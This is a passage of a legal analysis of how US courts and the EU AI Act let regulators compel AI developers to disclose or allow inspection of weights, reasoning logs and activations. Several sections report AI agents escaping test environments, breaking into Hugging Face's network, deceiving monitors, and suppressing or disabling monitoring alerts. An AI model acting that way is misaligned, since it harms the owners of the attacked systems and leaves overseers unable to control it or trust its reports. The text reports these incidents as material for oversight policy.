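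AB 2013 requires disclosures closer to the terms of service. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare AI models before choosing one. He applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use information about training data, but left open whether California could achieve its goal with less disclosure.

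On appeal, xAI wants strict scrutiny. California argues for a lenient standard and calls the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief from the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, also supports a lenient standard for accurate information about products. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad win for xAI could endanger nearly any disclosure law, including those on AI safety in California and New York.

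A Ninth Circuit decision on 9 November 2026 offers a clue to how the court may rule on training-data disclosure. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the court let California require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court held that requirements to disclose emissions elsewhere in the supply chain and to report on climate-related financial risk probably violated the First Amendment. A list of training-data sources seems closer to the disclosure the court allowed, because a developer knows what data it used and does not have to predict anything.

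### What a competitor could copy

Musser explains why secrecy matters more to AI developers than to most companies. Copyright requires a human author, but weights come from a mathematical training process. Patents cover only sufficiently specific inventions, while much AI progress comes from better data, more computing power and practical know-how. Trade-secret law is therefore often the only protection available, and information loses that protection once it is published.

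A competitor with a copy of the weights would avoid the cost of training. Raw reasoning is valuable because a competitor can use it for distillation, which is training one model to imitate another. The competitor collects many problems and the stronger model's answers, then trains its own model to predict those answers token by token. If the examples include the reasoning, the second model can learn how to work through a problem as well as what to conclude.

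DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, showed in January 2025 that a smaller model can learn more by copying a larger model's reasoning than by trial and error. It trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples generated with its reasoning model, R1. One of them, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. A model of the same size that learned by trial and error, without R1's examples, solved only 47 per cent.

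The amount of reasoning disclosed matters, however. If DeepSeek's examples averaged 2,000 tokens each, they came to 1.6 billion tokens. A million-token log of an agent's reasoning during an intrusion would be less than a thousandth of that. One such log could still reveal an unusual technique, but it would not let a competitor reproduce the model. A developer that shows its raw reasoning to every customer has no secret in that text.

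Musser points out that competitors can also distil a model from the ordinary answers they get by paying for access. This weakens the claim that publishing a few more outputs would destroy a secret, except where those outputs include reasoning that customers never see.

### Three possible duties

Both constitutional challenges would probably fail against a state law that made developers publish a summary of their safety tests, including how often an agent tried to leave its test environment. A count of escape attempts does not help anyone build a competing model, and under *Monsanto* a developer could not claim lost customers as a taking. The summary can leave out the test questions, which might be secret. Hattingh notes that two existing laws on catastrophic AI risk, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, exempt trade secrets.

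The speech problem would be more serious if the state also asked the developer how likely its model was to cause a catastrophe, because the answer would be a judgement about a disputed subject. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a similar law that required online businesses to report on the risk that their products would expose children to harmful content. The Ninth Circuit blocked it because businesses had to give their opinions on that risk. A legislature would be safer asking for the number of tests, the method and the results, and letting the public judge the danger.

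A duty to publish all raw chain-of-thought would probably fail. If a developer hides its model's reasoning, publication would destroy a valuable secret that the developer reasonably expected to keep, so two of the three *Penn Central* factors would favour the developer. The logs also contain users' private information. On the speech claim, the state could argue that a log is just a factual record of what the model wrote. The developer would answer that it was being forced to publish, under its own name, insults or political claims that it rejects. Even under *Central Hudson*, the state would struggle to explain why customers need millions of pages of reasoning when test results would help them more.

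A narrower duty would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge. For example, if an agent broke into a hospital's network, a state could require the developer to publish the passages showing how the agent chose its target, with patients' details and dangerous instructions removed. A competitor would gain little from those passages, and the public would have a clear reason to read them.

Confidential access to activations raises a different property question, because competitors do not learn the secret. The developer can still use the material, sell access to its model and sue anyone who steals it. The total-loss rule should therefore not apply, and under *Penn Central* the economic loss would be small unless the regulator's poor security made a leak likely. The EU's AI Act takes this approach by pairing the Commission's power to inspect models under Article 92 with a duty of confidentiality.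 But the EPA would have violated Monsanto's rights by using its data to approve a competitor's product even if it had kept the data secret, so a regulator should not use one developer's activations to help another improve its model.

Confidential access also raises less of a speech problem, because a developer that lets an examiner record activations does not have to express anything. If the regulator demands a written explanation of what the activations mean, the developer has to speak, and the First Amendment may still apply even if the explanation goes only to an official. The reports in *X Corp.* went to the attorney general too, although the law also required him to publish them. A regulator can mostly avoid this dispute by having its own experts interpret the activations. Its harder constitutional problem will be the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches of business premises and records.

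### Secrecy as the price of a licence

Musser offers lawmakers four proposals for reducing the risk that a court will strike down a disclosure law.

One approach is to set performance standards where possible, rather than treat transparency as the answer to every problem. For example, a state could limit how often a loan model's answer may change when an examiner changes only the applicant's birthplace. The bank would not have to publish anything about the model, but the regulator would still need enough access to check compliance.

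Musser also proposes that lawmakers not promise secrecy for material they may later want to publish. This follows from *Monsanto*, where the company's claim rested on such a promise. But it makes confidential access harder, since developers will resist handing over activations without a promise of secrecy. Lawmakers could avoid this by specifying in advance which material stays confidential, such as weights and activations, and which findings the regulator may publish.

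Third, the law should include a procedure for compensation, such as arbitration. The statute in *Philip Morris* had none, and the court struck down the whole statute. Arbitration would work well for a modest secret, such as a method of cleaning data, but would be of little use if a state published the weights of a leading model, because the award could run to billions of dollars.

Musser's last proposal is to prepare for a lawsuit. The government does not always have to pay when it takes property in an emergency, and states have traditionally had more freedom to regulate property to protect public health. Musser thinks a duty to share safety-testing procedures could arguably fit within those principles, but no court has decided this.

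The second proposal raises the hardest legal question, which is whether the government can make a company give up a secret in return for a licence. Supporters rely on the Court's treatment of data that Monsanto submitted after 1978. The company knew the conditions, wanted the registration and could have kept its research private by not applying. Several scholars conclude that a company has no takings claim if the law never promised secrecy.

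Opponents reply that under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not require someone to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a permit. They can cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the government required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop and argued that the growers had accepted this by choosing to sell raisins. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government can withhold until the seller gives up a right. A developer could make the same argument about selling software.

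But *Horne* did not overrule *Monsanto*. The Court distinguished it partly because pesticides are dangerous and the information concerned their dangers. On that reasoning, a state has a strong case for attaching disclosure conditions to an agent that can break into company networks, provided the information helps people understand or reduce that risk, but a weak case for demanding the training methods of a model that summarises meetings.

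California can argue that a developer who objects to AB 2013 is free to stay out of the state's market. Hattingh finds this argument much weaker for models released before the law existed, because a company that offered a model to Californians in 2023 cannot go back and withhold it.

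## City of Los Angeles v. Patel: how far an American regulator may inspect

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. It protects companies as well as people, so a company that develops AI can invoke it, even though companies have no privilege against self-incrimination. The amendment rarely lets a developer refuse an official demand permanently, but it often entitles the developer to have a judge review the demand before the developer must comply. The main modern decision on that right is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a dispute over motel guest registers.

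### Hotel registers and the right to object first

Los Angeles required hotels to record details about every guest, including name, address, car, room number and method of payment, and to keep the records for 90 days. Any police officer could demand to see them without a warrant. Police could arrest an operator who refused, and a court could impose up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. A group of motel owners challenged the inspection rule, but not the duty to keep records.

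The Supreme Court struck down the rule five to four. Justice Sotomayor wrote that a business must be able to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing a penalty for refusing, unless there is an emergency or the business consents. She pointed out that under the city's rule, police could search a hotel ten times a day for three months, find nothing, and still arrest the operator for refusing the next search.

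This right places little burden on the authorities. An officer can issue an administrative subpoena, a demand that needs no judge's approval in advance, and a judge reviews it only if the operator objects. If the officer reasonably suspects that the operator will alter the register, the officer can guard it until the hearing.

Suppose a state made AI developers show any agent's reasoning logs to an inspector on request, with a $1 million fine for refusing. That law would have the same defect as the city's rule. The legislature could fix it by giving the developer ten days to petition a judge and imposing the fine only if the developer lost and still refused. An inspector can't guard a data centre, so the law should also make the developer preserve the logs and weights once the demand arrives.

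A regulator doesn't need a law compelling access to query a model that the developer sells to the public. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a detective who bought magazines in an adult bookshop had not conducted a search, and opening an account with a chatbot company is similar. The Fourth Amendment matters when the regulator wants something customers don't get, such as an unreleased model, its hidden chain-of-thought or its activations.

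### Could frontier AI become a closely regulated industry?

Some businesses do not get the advance review that *Patel* requires. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers visited a Brooklyn junkyard where Joseph Burger dismantled cars and sold the parts. He had neither the licence nor the record of vehicles that state law required. Without a warrant, the officers copied identification numbers from vehicles and parts in the yard, then checked the numbers and found that some of the items were stolen.

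The Supreme Court upheld the search because junkyards were a closely regulated industry, whose owners have less reason to expect privacy from inspectors. Even in such an industry, a warrantless inspection has to meet three conditions:

- The regulation must serve a substantial government interest.
- Warrantless inspections must be necessary for the regulation to work.
- The law must tell owners to expect inspections and limit when, where and what officials may inspect.

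The majority in *Patel* said that the Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, because nothing inherent in running one poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Justice Scalia replied in dissent that lower courts had recognised many more, including nursing homes, barbershops and rabbit dealers.

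Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, would find it harder than hotels to deny that their business is dangerous, because their agents can break into the networks of people who never dealt with them. Being new would not necessarily exempt the industry from warrantless inspection. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mine inspections, the Court observed that if inspectors could search only long-regulated industries without a warrant, they could never do so in a new and dangerous one, such as nuclear power. Inspections might also need to be unannounced, since a developer with advance notice could delete logs or present a different version of its model.

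AI is currently regulated too lightly in the United States for the exception for closely regulated industries to apply. Los Angeles hotels had to hold a licence, collect taxes, post their rates and meet sanitary standards, and the Court still did not consider them closely regulated. AI developers need no statutory licence to train or release a model, and the main state laws on frontier AI only require them to publish documents and report incidents. If duties like these were enough, inspectors could enter many ordinary businesses without a warrant, which the Court refused to allow for workplace-safety inspections in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978).

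A licensing law could change this. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers how the government could require approval before a developer trains or releases a model, using the regulation of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors as examples. A nuclear operator needs a permit to build a reactor and a licence to run it. A similar scheme for AI, with clearly defined inspections, might well satisfy *Burger*. The paper concludes that Congress would have to pass new legislation to give agencies the power to require approval, and that the agencies' procedures may be too slow for AI.

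Even then, the exception would help inspectors less than it did in Burger's junkyard, where they could read the numbers off the cars. An inspector who arrived unannounced would still need the developer's engineers to load the model, run it and record its activations. An unannounced visit would mainly help inspectors secure the logs and weights before anyone could alter them. A duty to preserve them, with heavy penalties for breaking it, might work nearly as well.

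### The lenient test for subpoenas

An authority willing to give notice can obtain information much more easily. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, ordered salt producers to stop certain pricing practices. It later demanded detailed reports showing that they were complying, and the companies refused.

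The Supreme Court sided with the FTC. Justice Jackson compared an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or simply to make sure that it isn't. A court should enforce an agency's demand if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant.

A demand for one agent's reasoning logs from the days of an intrusion would easily pass this test. A demand for "everything showing the model's attitude to humans" might be too indefinite. The weights are easy to identify, but an agency that already had complete logs would have to explain what it could learn from the weights beyond what the logs show.

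*Morton Salt* also means that the Fourth Amendment does not limit an agency to existing files, because the companies in that case had to write the reports the FTC demanded. The agency still needs a statute that authorises the demand, and a power to require reports does not obviously include a power to make a developer run its model again and record the activations. An agency could ask for a report on the results of such a run, but the developer would have a serious argument that this was an order to conduct an experiment.

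### When the user has a claim

Users may also have Fourth Amendment rights in a developer's records. The Supreme Court traditionally held that people lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it declined to extend that rule to detailed location records. Investigators of a series of robberies had used a court order, which required less evidence than a warrant, to obtain 127 days of records from Timothy Carpenter's phone company. The records placed his phone at 12,898 points. The Court held five to four that the investigators needed a warrant, because the records revealed so much about his life and a phone generates them without any deliberate act by its owner.

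Justice Alito objected in dissent that the government has never needed a warrant to subpoena documents. Chief Justice Roberts answered that the Court had never let the government subpoena a third party for records in which a suspect has a reasonable expectation of privacy. If users have that expectation in their chatbot conversations, investigators who want to read them may have to satisfy more than the lenient *Morton Salt* test.

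In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court had already required a warrant for emails stored with an internet provider. Conversations with a chatbot can be just as private. The government could reply that an email provider only carries messages between other people, while a chatbot user addresses the company's own product. That difference is real, but it is a weak reason to protect someone who asks a chatbot about an illness less than someone who emails a doctor.

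The user's claim is strongest when the government is investigating the user. A regulator investigating the developer can often ask for logs without names or choose incidents that involved no customer, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents taking part in OpenAI's own tests.

An authority might also approach the cloud company whose computers the developer rents. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made cloud companies report foreign customers' training runs for certain large models, along with the customers' names and payment details. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that the government can probably require objective figures, such as how much computing power a customer used. But she thinks customers keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in content they have taken steps to protect. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption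 and confidential computing, which processes data in isolated hardware so that even the cloud company cannot read it.

Lu's argument would help a developer that keeps its weights encrypted on rented computers. It would be less useful to a customer who stores the encrypted reasoning that OpenAI or Anthropic sends back, because those companies can read it.

### What American authorities can demand

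The statutes that officials can use against frontier developers were mostly written for documents. The table shows what each power covers as of December 2026.

| Power | Documents | Running model | Internal states | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC information order | Yes, and written answers | No express right | Stored logs, if relevant | Yes, through the courts |
| FTC civil investigative demand | Yes, and testimony | No express right | Stored logs and probably weights | Yes, through the courts |
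| California's SB 53 | Safety plans, risk summaries and incident reports | No | No | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports | No | No | From 1 January 2027 |
| June 2026 executive order | Unclear | Yes, before release | Unclear | No |
| Export controls | Records | No, but officials can restrict its release | No express right | Yes |

The FTC can use an information order to study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, asking how they tested chatbots that act as companions. It uses a civil investigative demand to investigate suspected violations, such as deceiving customers. In 2023 it sent one to OpenAI, asking, among other things, about false statements ChatGPT had made about real people. The statute covers logs and electronic files, so it covers stored reasoning and probably weights.

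If a company refuses either kind of demand, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it, so the company gets the review that *Patel* requires. Duball noted reports from late September 2026 that the FTC was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. The FTC may therefore be the federal agency most likely to test whether a demand for "electronic files" includes a model's weights.

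California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

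One kind of incident that SB 53 requires developers to report is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A developer might discover the deception by reading the model's chain-of-thought or activations, but SB 53 gives officials no right to see that evidence and check the developer's account.

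New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and its main duties begin on 1 January 2027. The act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. That office will receive developers' reports but will have no express right to run their models or record activations.

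The executive order comes closer to inspection because it called for a voluntary framework giving the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. It expressly created no licensing requirement, but on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

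Access to a model before release may mean only the ability to query it. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the government would not disclose details of the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether its testers see weights, activations or raw reasoning. Duball reported in October that companies were starting to adopt a new self-regulatory safety framework from Trump.

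A company that consents to inspection gives up its Fourth Amendment objection. A developer could argue that its consent was not voluntary if it feared that officials would otherwise block its next release, but bringing the case would antagonise those officials. The arrangement also does little to make AI a closely regulated industry. *Burger* requires a law that gives businesses notice of what to expect and limits inspectors' discretion, and an unpublished framework does neither.

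### California sues to see inside

California has no statute that lets its attorney general, Rob Bonta, inspect OpenAI's models. He opened an investigation after the Hugging Face breach and served an investigative subpoena on 30 September 2026, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November.

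California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. By his account, the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, which described some incidents in general terms. OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. It had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

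OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

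Bonta could have asked a court just to enforce the subpoena. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), California's Supreme Court adopted a test much like *Morton Salt*'s, so he would have had a good chance of getting relevant, clearly described records. A full lawsuit takes longer, but it also lets him seek changes to how OpenAI tests its models.

The lawsuit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about interference with rights the community shares. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a LessWrong post that summarizes the claims, does not list SB 53 among them. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its unsafe testing endangers anyone with an internet-connected computer.

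*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight other states sued OpenAI on 14 October, in separate complaints that share lawyers and long identical passages. Vinyas notes that most of these lawsuits rely on the agent incidents mainly because OpenAI allegedly hid them from ChatGPT's users, whereas California also treats the owners of the attacked systems as victims. This difference could affect what each state can obtain. For a claim that OpenAI misled its customers, the most useful evidence may be its public statements and the internal reports that contradict them. California also has to show how the agents escaped and what OpenAI could have done about it, so it can much more easily justify a demand for the agents' logs as relevant.

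California's discovery rules, like the federal ones, let a party test electronic information that its opponent holds. Bonta could therefore argue that an expert should be allowed to run the model on inputs from an incident and record its activations. He can also question OpenAI's engineers under oath, though any who fear prosecution can invoke their own privilege against self-incrimination. OpenAI can object to the burden or ask for a protective order.

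The complaint says little about the agents' reasoning, and its introduction describes their conduct without quoting any chain-of-thought. It states that OpenAI's models often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to complete their tasks. In another passage, which Boone quotes, Bonta alleges that the models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". He also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

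An alert that disappeared can prove that monitoring failed, but not that an agent tried to deceive anyone. To support the allegation of deception, Bonta will probably want the reasoning logs and evidence that they are faithful. The logs could also support his simpler claim that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the breach. OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. If earlier logs show agents discussing their escape, Bonta can ask whether anyone at OpenAI read them and, if not, why not.

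The financial penalties may matter less than the evidence. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, so if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be only $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements to individual users separately. The state also wants OpenAI to repay money and surrender profits gained from unlawful practices.

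Vinyas calls the changes California wants the court to order "somewhat underspecified". A commenter on the post, Garrett Baker, doubts that the case will move fast enough to have any effect unless the state seeks a preliminary injunction. If the case reaches a judgment or settlement, California could ask for regular access to incident logs and for outside experts to test OpenAI's containment. The FTC has often obtained similar terms in privacy settlements, including 20 years of independent assessments. Such terms would give California continuing access to OpenAI, but any other developer could still insist on a separate subpoena or lawsuit.

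## Article 92 of the EU AI Act: a legal power to look inside a model

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the inspection power that California's attorney general lacks. The Commission exercises this power through its AI Office and can use it on general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The power took effect on 2 August 2026. Under a regulation the Commission adopted in July, access can extend to a model's weights and to its state while it runs.

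Only regulators can use Article 92. If a bank used a model to refuse someone a loan, that person could not invoke the article, although the AI Office could examine the same model for its own reasons.

### From a request to a recall

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Act's powers escalate. The first, Article 91, lets the Commission demand the documentation that developers must keep and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. The Commission would most naturally use this power to obtain the reasoning logs from a past intrusion.

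Article 92 covers evaluations. The European Commission's *Article 92*, a page with the current text, gives two grounds for one:

- to assess whether a developer complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient
- to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. A formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt this but isn't required.

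The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before conducting an evaluation on either ground. Only the first ground also requires it to request information beforehand. An agent that breaks into other companies' networks would very likely fall under the second ground, so the office could conduct an evaluation without requesting information first.

Under Article 93 the Commission can require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can demand measures against a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Act attaches no such condition to a recall, though a court would probably expect good evidence for one. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman publicly mentioned recalls in September 2026, after the summer's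 agent incidents.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. The 3 per cent limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own", so a developer can't avoid a penalty by preventing the Commission from finding a violation.

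Article 78 protects what the Commission obtains. Officials may request only strictly necessary data, and they must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it. The article expressly covers trade secrets and source code. It doesn't mention weights, but weights that a developer keeps secret would count as a trade secret.

### What "access" means

Article 92 allows the Commission to request access to a model through application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which software queries a model, or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists, non-exhaustively, what this access may include in its Article 2: the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model",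 and every level of access that the developer's employees have.

The regulation mentions neither activations nor chain-of-thought, but the phrase about the system state seems to cover both. An evaluator who can inspect the state can record activations and read hidden reasoning as the model writes it. The power to modify the state also allows causal tests, such as altering the activations that represent a foreign birthplace in the loan case. None of the American statutes on frontier AI grants powers this broad.

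"Access to model weights" could mean a copy or only the ability to work with the weights on the developer's machines. The difference matters greatly to a developer, since a copy held by the Commission is one more that someone could steal. Each access decision must specify the technical means, components and conditions, so the Commission has to choose between the two. It can also set minimum speeds, which stops a developer from granting access through a connection too slow to use.

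The Commission can also make the developer disable any logging of what the evaluators do, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, the developer could see the test questions and train its model to pass them. But if the weights leaked during an evaluation, nobody could use the developer's logs to find out how. A similar problem arose when newspapers lost their search results on OpenAI's machines and each side blamed the other. The Commission should therefore keep its own complete log, and the developer should keep the general security monitoring that detects intruders.

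A developer might argue that the regulation is partly invalid. Under EU law, an implementing regulation may add detail to an act but may not extend it, and the AI Act mentions source code but not weights, hosting infrastructure or disabled logs. The Commission has a good answer on weights, because Article 92 grants access to the model and the weights are the model. Its answer on logging is weaker, because it would have to rely on its power to set the "conditions for the evaluations", which arguably includes keeping the tests secret.

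### Outside experts and business secrets

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. Under Article 3 of the regulation, it must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. An automatic bar could exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models, since they often learned by working with developers. Christoph describes the supply of qualified evaluators as already thin.

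The experts must keep what they learn confidential and follow security protocols. The developer cannot veto an expert, but it can object that the expert is not independent or not qualified. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves this.

Articles 8 and 9 apply once the Commission moves towards fining a developer. It must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer then receives every document the findings mention, with other companies' secrets blacked out. A small group of its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the whole file without redactions, but may not share it with the developer. This arrangement closely resembles an American protective order. If the Commission compared how OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their agents, for example, OpenAI's outside experts could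 check the comparison without OpenAI learning how Anthropic's monitor works.

A company that wants secrecy has to claim it document by document and supply a redacted version. If it doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. The Commission can also disclose a genuine secret if an overriding interest justifies it, after giving the company a week to object.

These rules don't specify whether a developer can see the activation recordings behind the Commission's findings. The developer is entitled to the documents that the findings mention but not to the Commission's internal documents, and the recordings could fall into either group. Suppose the Commission cites a probe score as evidence that an agent concealed its plans. The developer would need the recorded activations, the examples used to train the probe, and the probe's results on known cases. If the Commission had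 also disabled the developer's logs, the developer might be unable to repeat the test. Lorne Semrau's prosecutors complained that they had no chance to observe his lie-detection scans, and a developer would have much the same complaint. The Commission could avoid this by attaching the recordings and the probe to its findings.

### What limits the power

The request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons. EU courts have enforced a similar duty in competition cases. In *HeidelbergCement v. Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled the Commission's demand for information from a cement company because the reasons were too vague to show what the Commission suspected. A demand for weights "to assess systemic risk" could fail for the same reason. It would be much safer for the Commission to state a specific purpose, such as finding out whether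 one named model recognises when it is being tested.

The access must also be proportionate and "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and Article 78 limits requests to what is strictly necessary. If the Commission only wants to know whether a model helps people make weapons, queries to a version without safeguards may be enough. The Commission would have a better case for access to the system state if it suspected that a model behaves differently when tested, because the model's answers alone could be misleading.

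A developer has two months to challenge an access decision before the EU's General Court, and must normally comply in the meantime. The developer can ask the court to suspend the decision, and would have a strong argument if the Commission wanted a copy of the weights, because no later judgment can undo a leak. In *Patel*, the US Supreme Court required a chance for review before any penalty. The EU procedure offers something comparable, since the Commission must hear the developer before imposing a fine, and the Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

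The power also has practical limits. Article 92 doesn't authorise unannounced visits, and the request has to set a deadline, so a developer has time to present a different version of its model. The Commission could reduce this risk by demanding a hash of the weights on the first day. Most leading developers also keep their models on servers outside Europe, which the Commission can't seize, though it can fine the developers or exclude a model from the EU market.

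### Orkem and the questions a company may refuse

American companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, as *Braswell* confirmed, but companies in the EU have a limited one under *Orkem v. Commission* (1989). The Commission suspected plastics producers of running a cartel and ordered one of them, Orkem, to answer questions or face a fine. Orkem objected that the Commission was forcing it to incriminate itself.

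The Court of Justice found that companies have no general right to stay silent. A company must hand over its documents and supply the facts it knows, even if the Commission will use them to prove an infringement. But because the Commission must prove the infringement, it may not compel answers that would amount to admitting it.

The Court held that the Commission could ask when and where producers had met and who had attended, but not what measures they had taken to support price increases, what purpose those measures had served, or how they had shared out sales quotas. In asking those last questions, the Commission had assumed that a cartel existed and invited Orkem to describe it.

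The distinction is hard to apply because a company that supplies enough facts has in effect confessed. The rule still prevents the Commission from making a company do the Commission's legal reasoning, but it covers only compelled answers. EU courts have held in competition cases that a company can't complain about an answer it was free to withhold. A developer should therefore check whether a request carries a penalty for not answering before it volunteers an explanation.

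### DB v. Consob and the silence of individuals

People have stronger protection. In *DB v. Consob* (2021), the Court of Justice held that EU law protects a natural person who refuses to answer a regulator if the answers might establish liability for an offence that carries criminal penalties, or administrative penalties severe enough to count as criminal. Consob, Italy's financial-markets regulator, had fined a man known as DB €300,000 for insider trading and another €50,000 for repeatedly postponing a hearing and then refusing to answer questions.

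This right covers facts as well as admissions. Consob couldn't rely on *Orkem* because the Court said the competition cases concern companies and do not extend to people by analogy. But the right doesn't excuse every failure to cooperate, and someone who refuses to attend a hearing or keeps delaying it may still face a penalty.

*DB v. Consob* is complicated to apply to an AI laboratory's staff because Article 101 allows fines only against developers. An engineer who explains why she released an agent does not risk an AI Act fine herself. Her answer could still help national prosecutors who suspect her of a computer crime, so if the Commission tried to compel it, the judgment would give her a good reason to refuse. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff, but Articles 91 and 92 do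 not expressly empower it to compel them to answer.

The rule might matter more for a developer who works alone. The Act defines a provider as a "natural or legal person", so someone who publishes a general-purpose model under his own name can face the fines personally. A fine of up to €15 million is probably severe enough to count as criminal, in which case he could refuse to answer even factual questions. He would weaken his position by incorporating, as he would in the United States.

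### Three requests to a laboratory

No court appears to have applied either judgment to the AI Act, whose enforcement began only in August. But the competition cases are a fairly good guide to what would happen if the Commission asked a laboratory for the following:

- (a) the reasoning logs from an agent's intrusion
- (b) activations from new runs on the same inputs
- (c) an explanation of why the agent acted as it did.

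The logs in (a) are existing documents, so the laboratory cannot rely on *Orkem* to withhold them, even if some lines read like admissions of wrongdoing.

For (b), the Commission would do best to use Article 92 and make the recordings itself. The laboratory would then provide access without answering questions. Article 92 requires the people authorised to represent a company to provide this access on its behalf, a role similar to that of the custodian in *Braswell*. A representative who feared prosecution might cite *DB v. Consob*, but that judgment protects a refusal to answer questions and doesn't obviously cover a refusal to open an account for an evaluator. The laboratory could more easily resist an Article 91 order to make the recordings, because a duty to supply information does not clearly include a duty to run an experiment.

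The request in (c) has to be broken into smaller questions. The Commission can ask questions of fact, such as which instructions the agent had, which monitors were running, what alerts they produced, who received them, and what the laboratory's researchers had found out about a particular feature. "Why did your risk assessment fail to anticipate the escape?" is different, because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the question assumes that the laboratory did this badly. Asking why the laboratory switched off a monitor comes close to the questions about purpose that the Court struck out in *Orkem*.

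A question about the agent's own motives, such as "Why did the agent attack this company?", falls between these. It concerns a machine, so the answer may admit nothing about the laboratory. But an honest answer might be that the agent had open internet access and was rewarded for finding the test answers, which comes close to admitting poor safeguards. The Commission could avoid the dispute by asking for the network settings and the reward rules separately.

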